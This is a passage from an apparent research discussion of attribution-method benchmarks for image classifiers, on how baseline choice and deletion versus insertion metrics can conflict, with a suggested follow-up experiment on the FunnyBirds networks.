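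Changing the baseline can change the ranking in two ways. The correct ranking may differ between baselines, and the replacement pixels can confuse the classifier. A benchmark that reports only the change in ranking cannot separate these effects.

Deletion and insertion are the hardest pair to classify. Interactions between features can make them conflict without any error, but on photographs, mismatched removal operators and out-of-distribution images may also contribute. The matching orders in FunnyBirds suggest that cleaner removal might resolve some of the conflict, but those two checks use only a selected set of parts rather than the whole ranking. Running full deletion and insertion curves on the FunnyBirds networks, removing parts one at a time, would show how much of the conflict remains without these artefacts.
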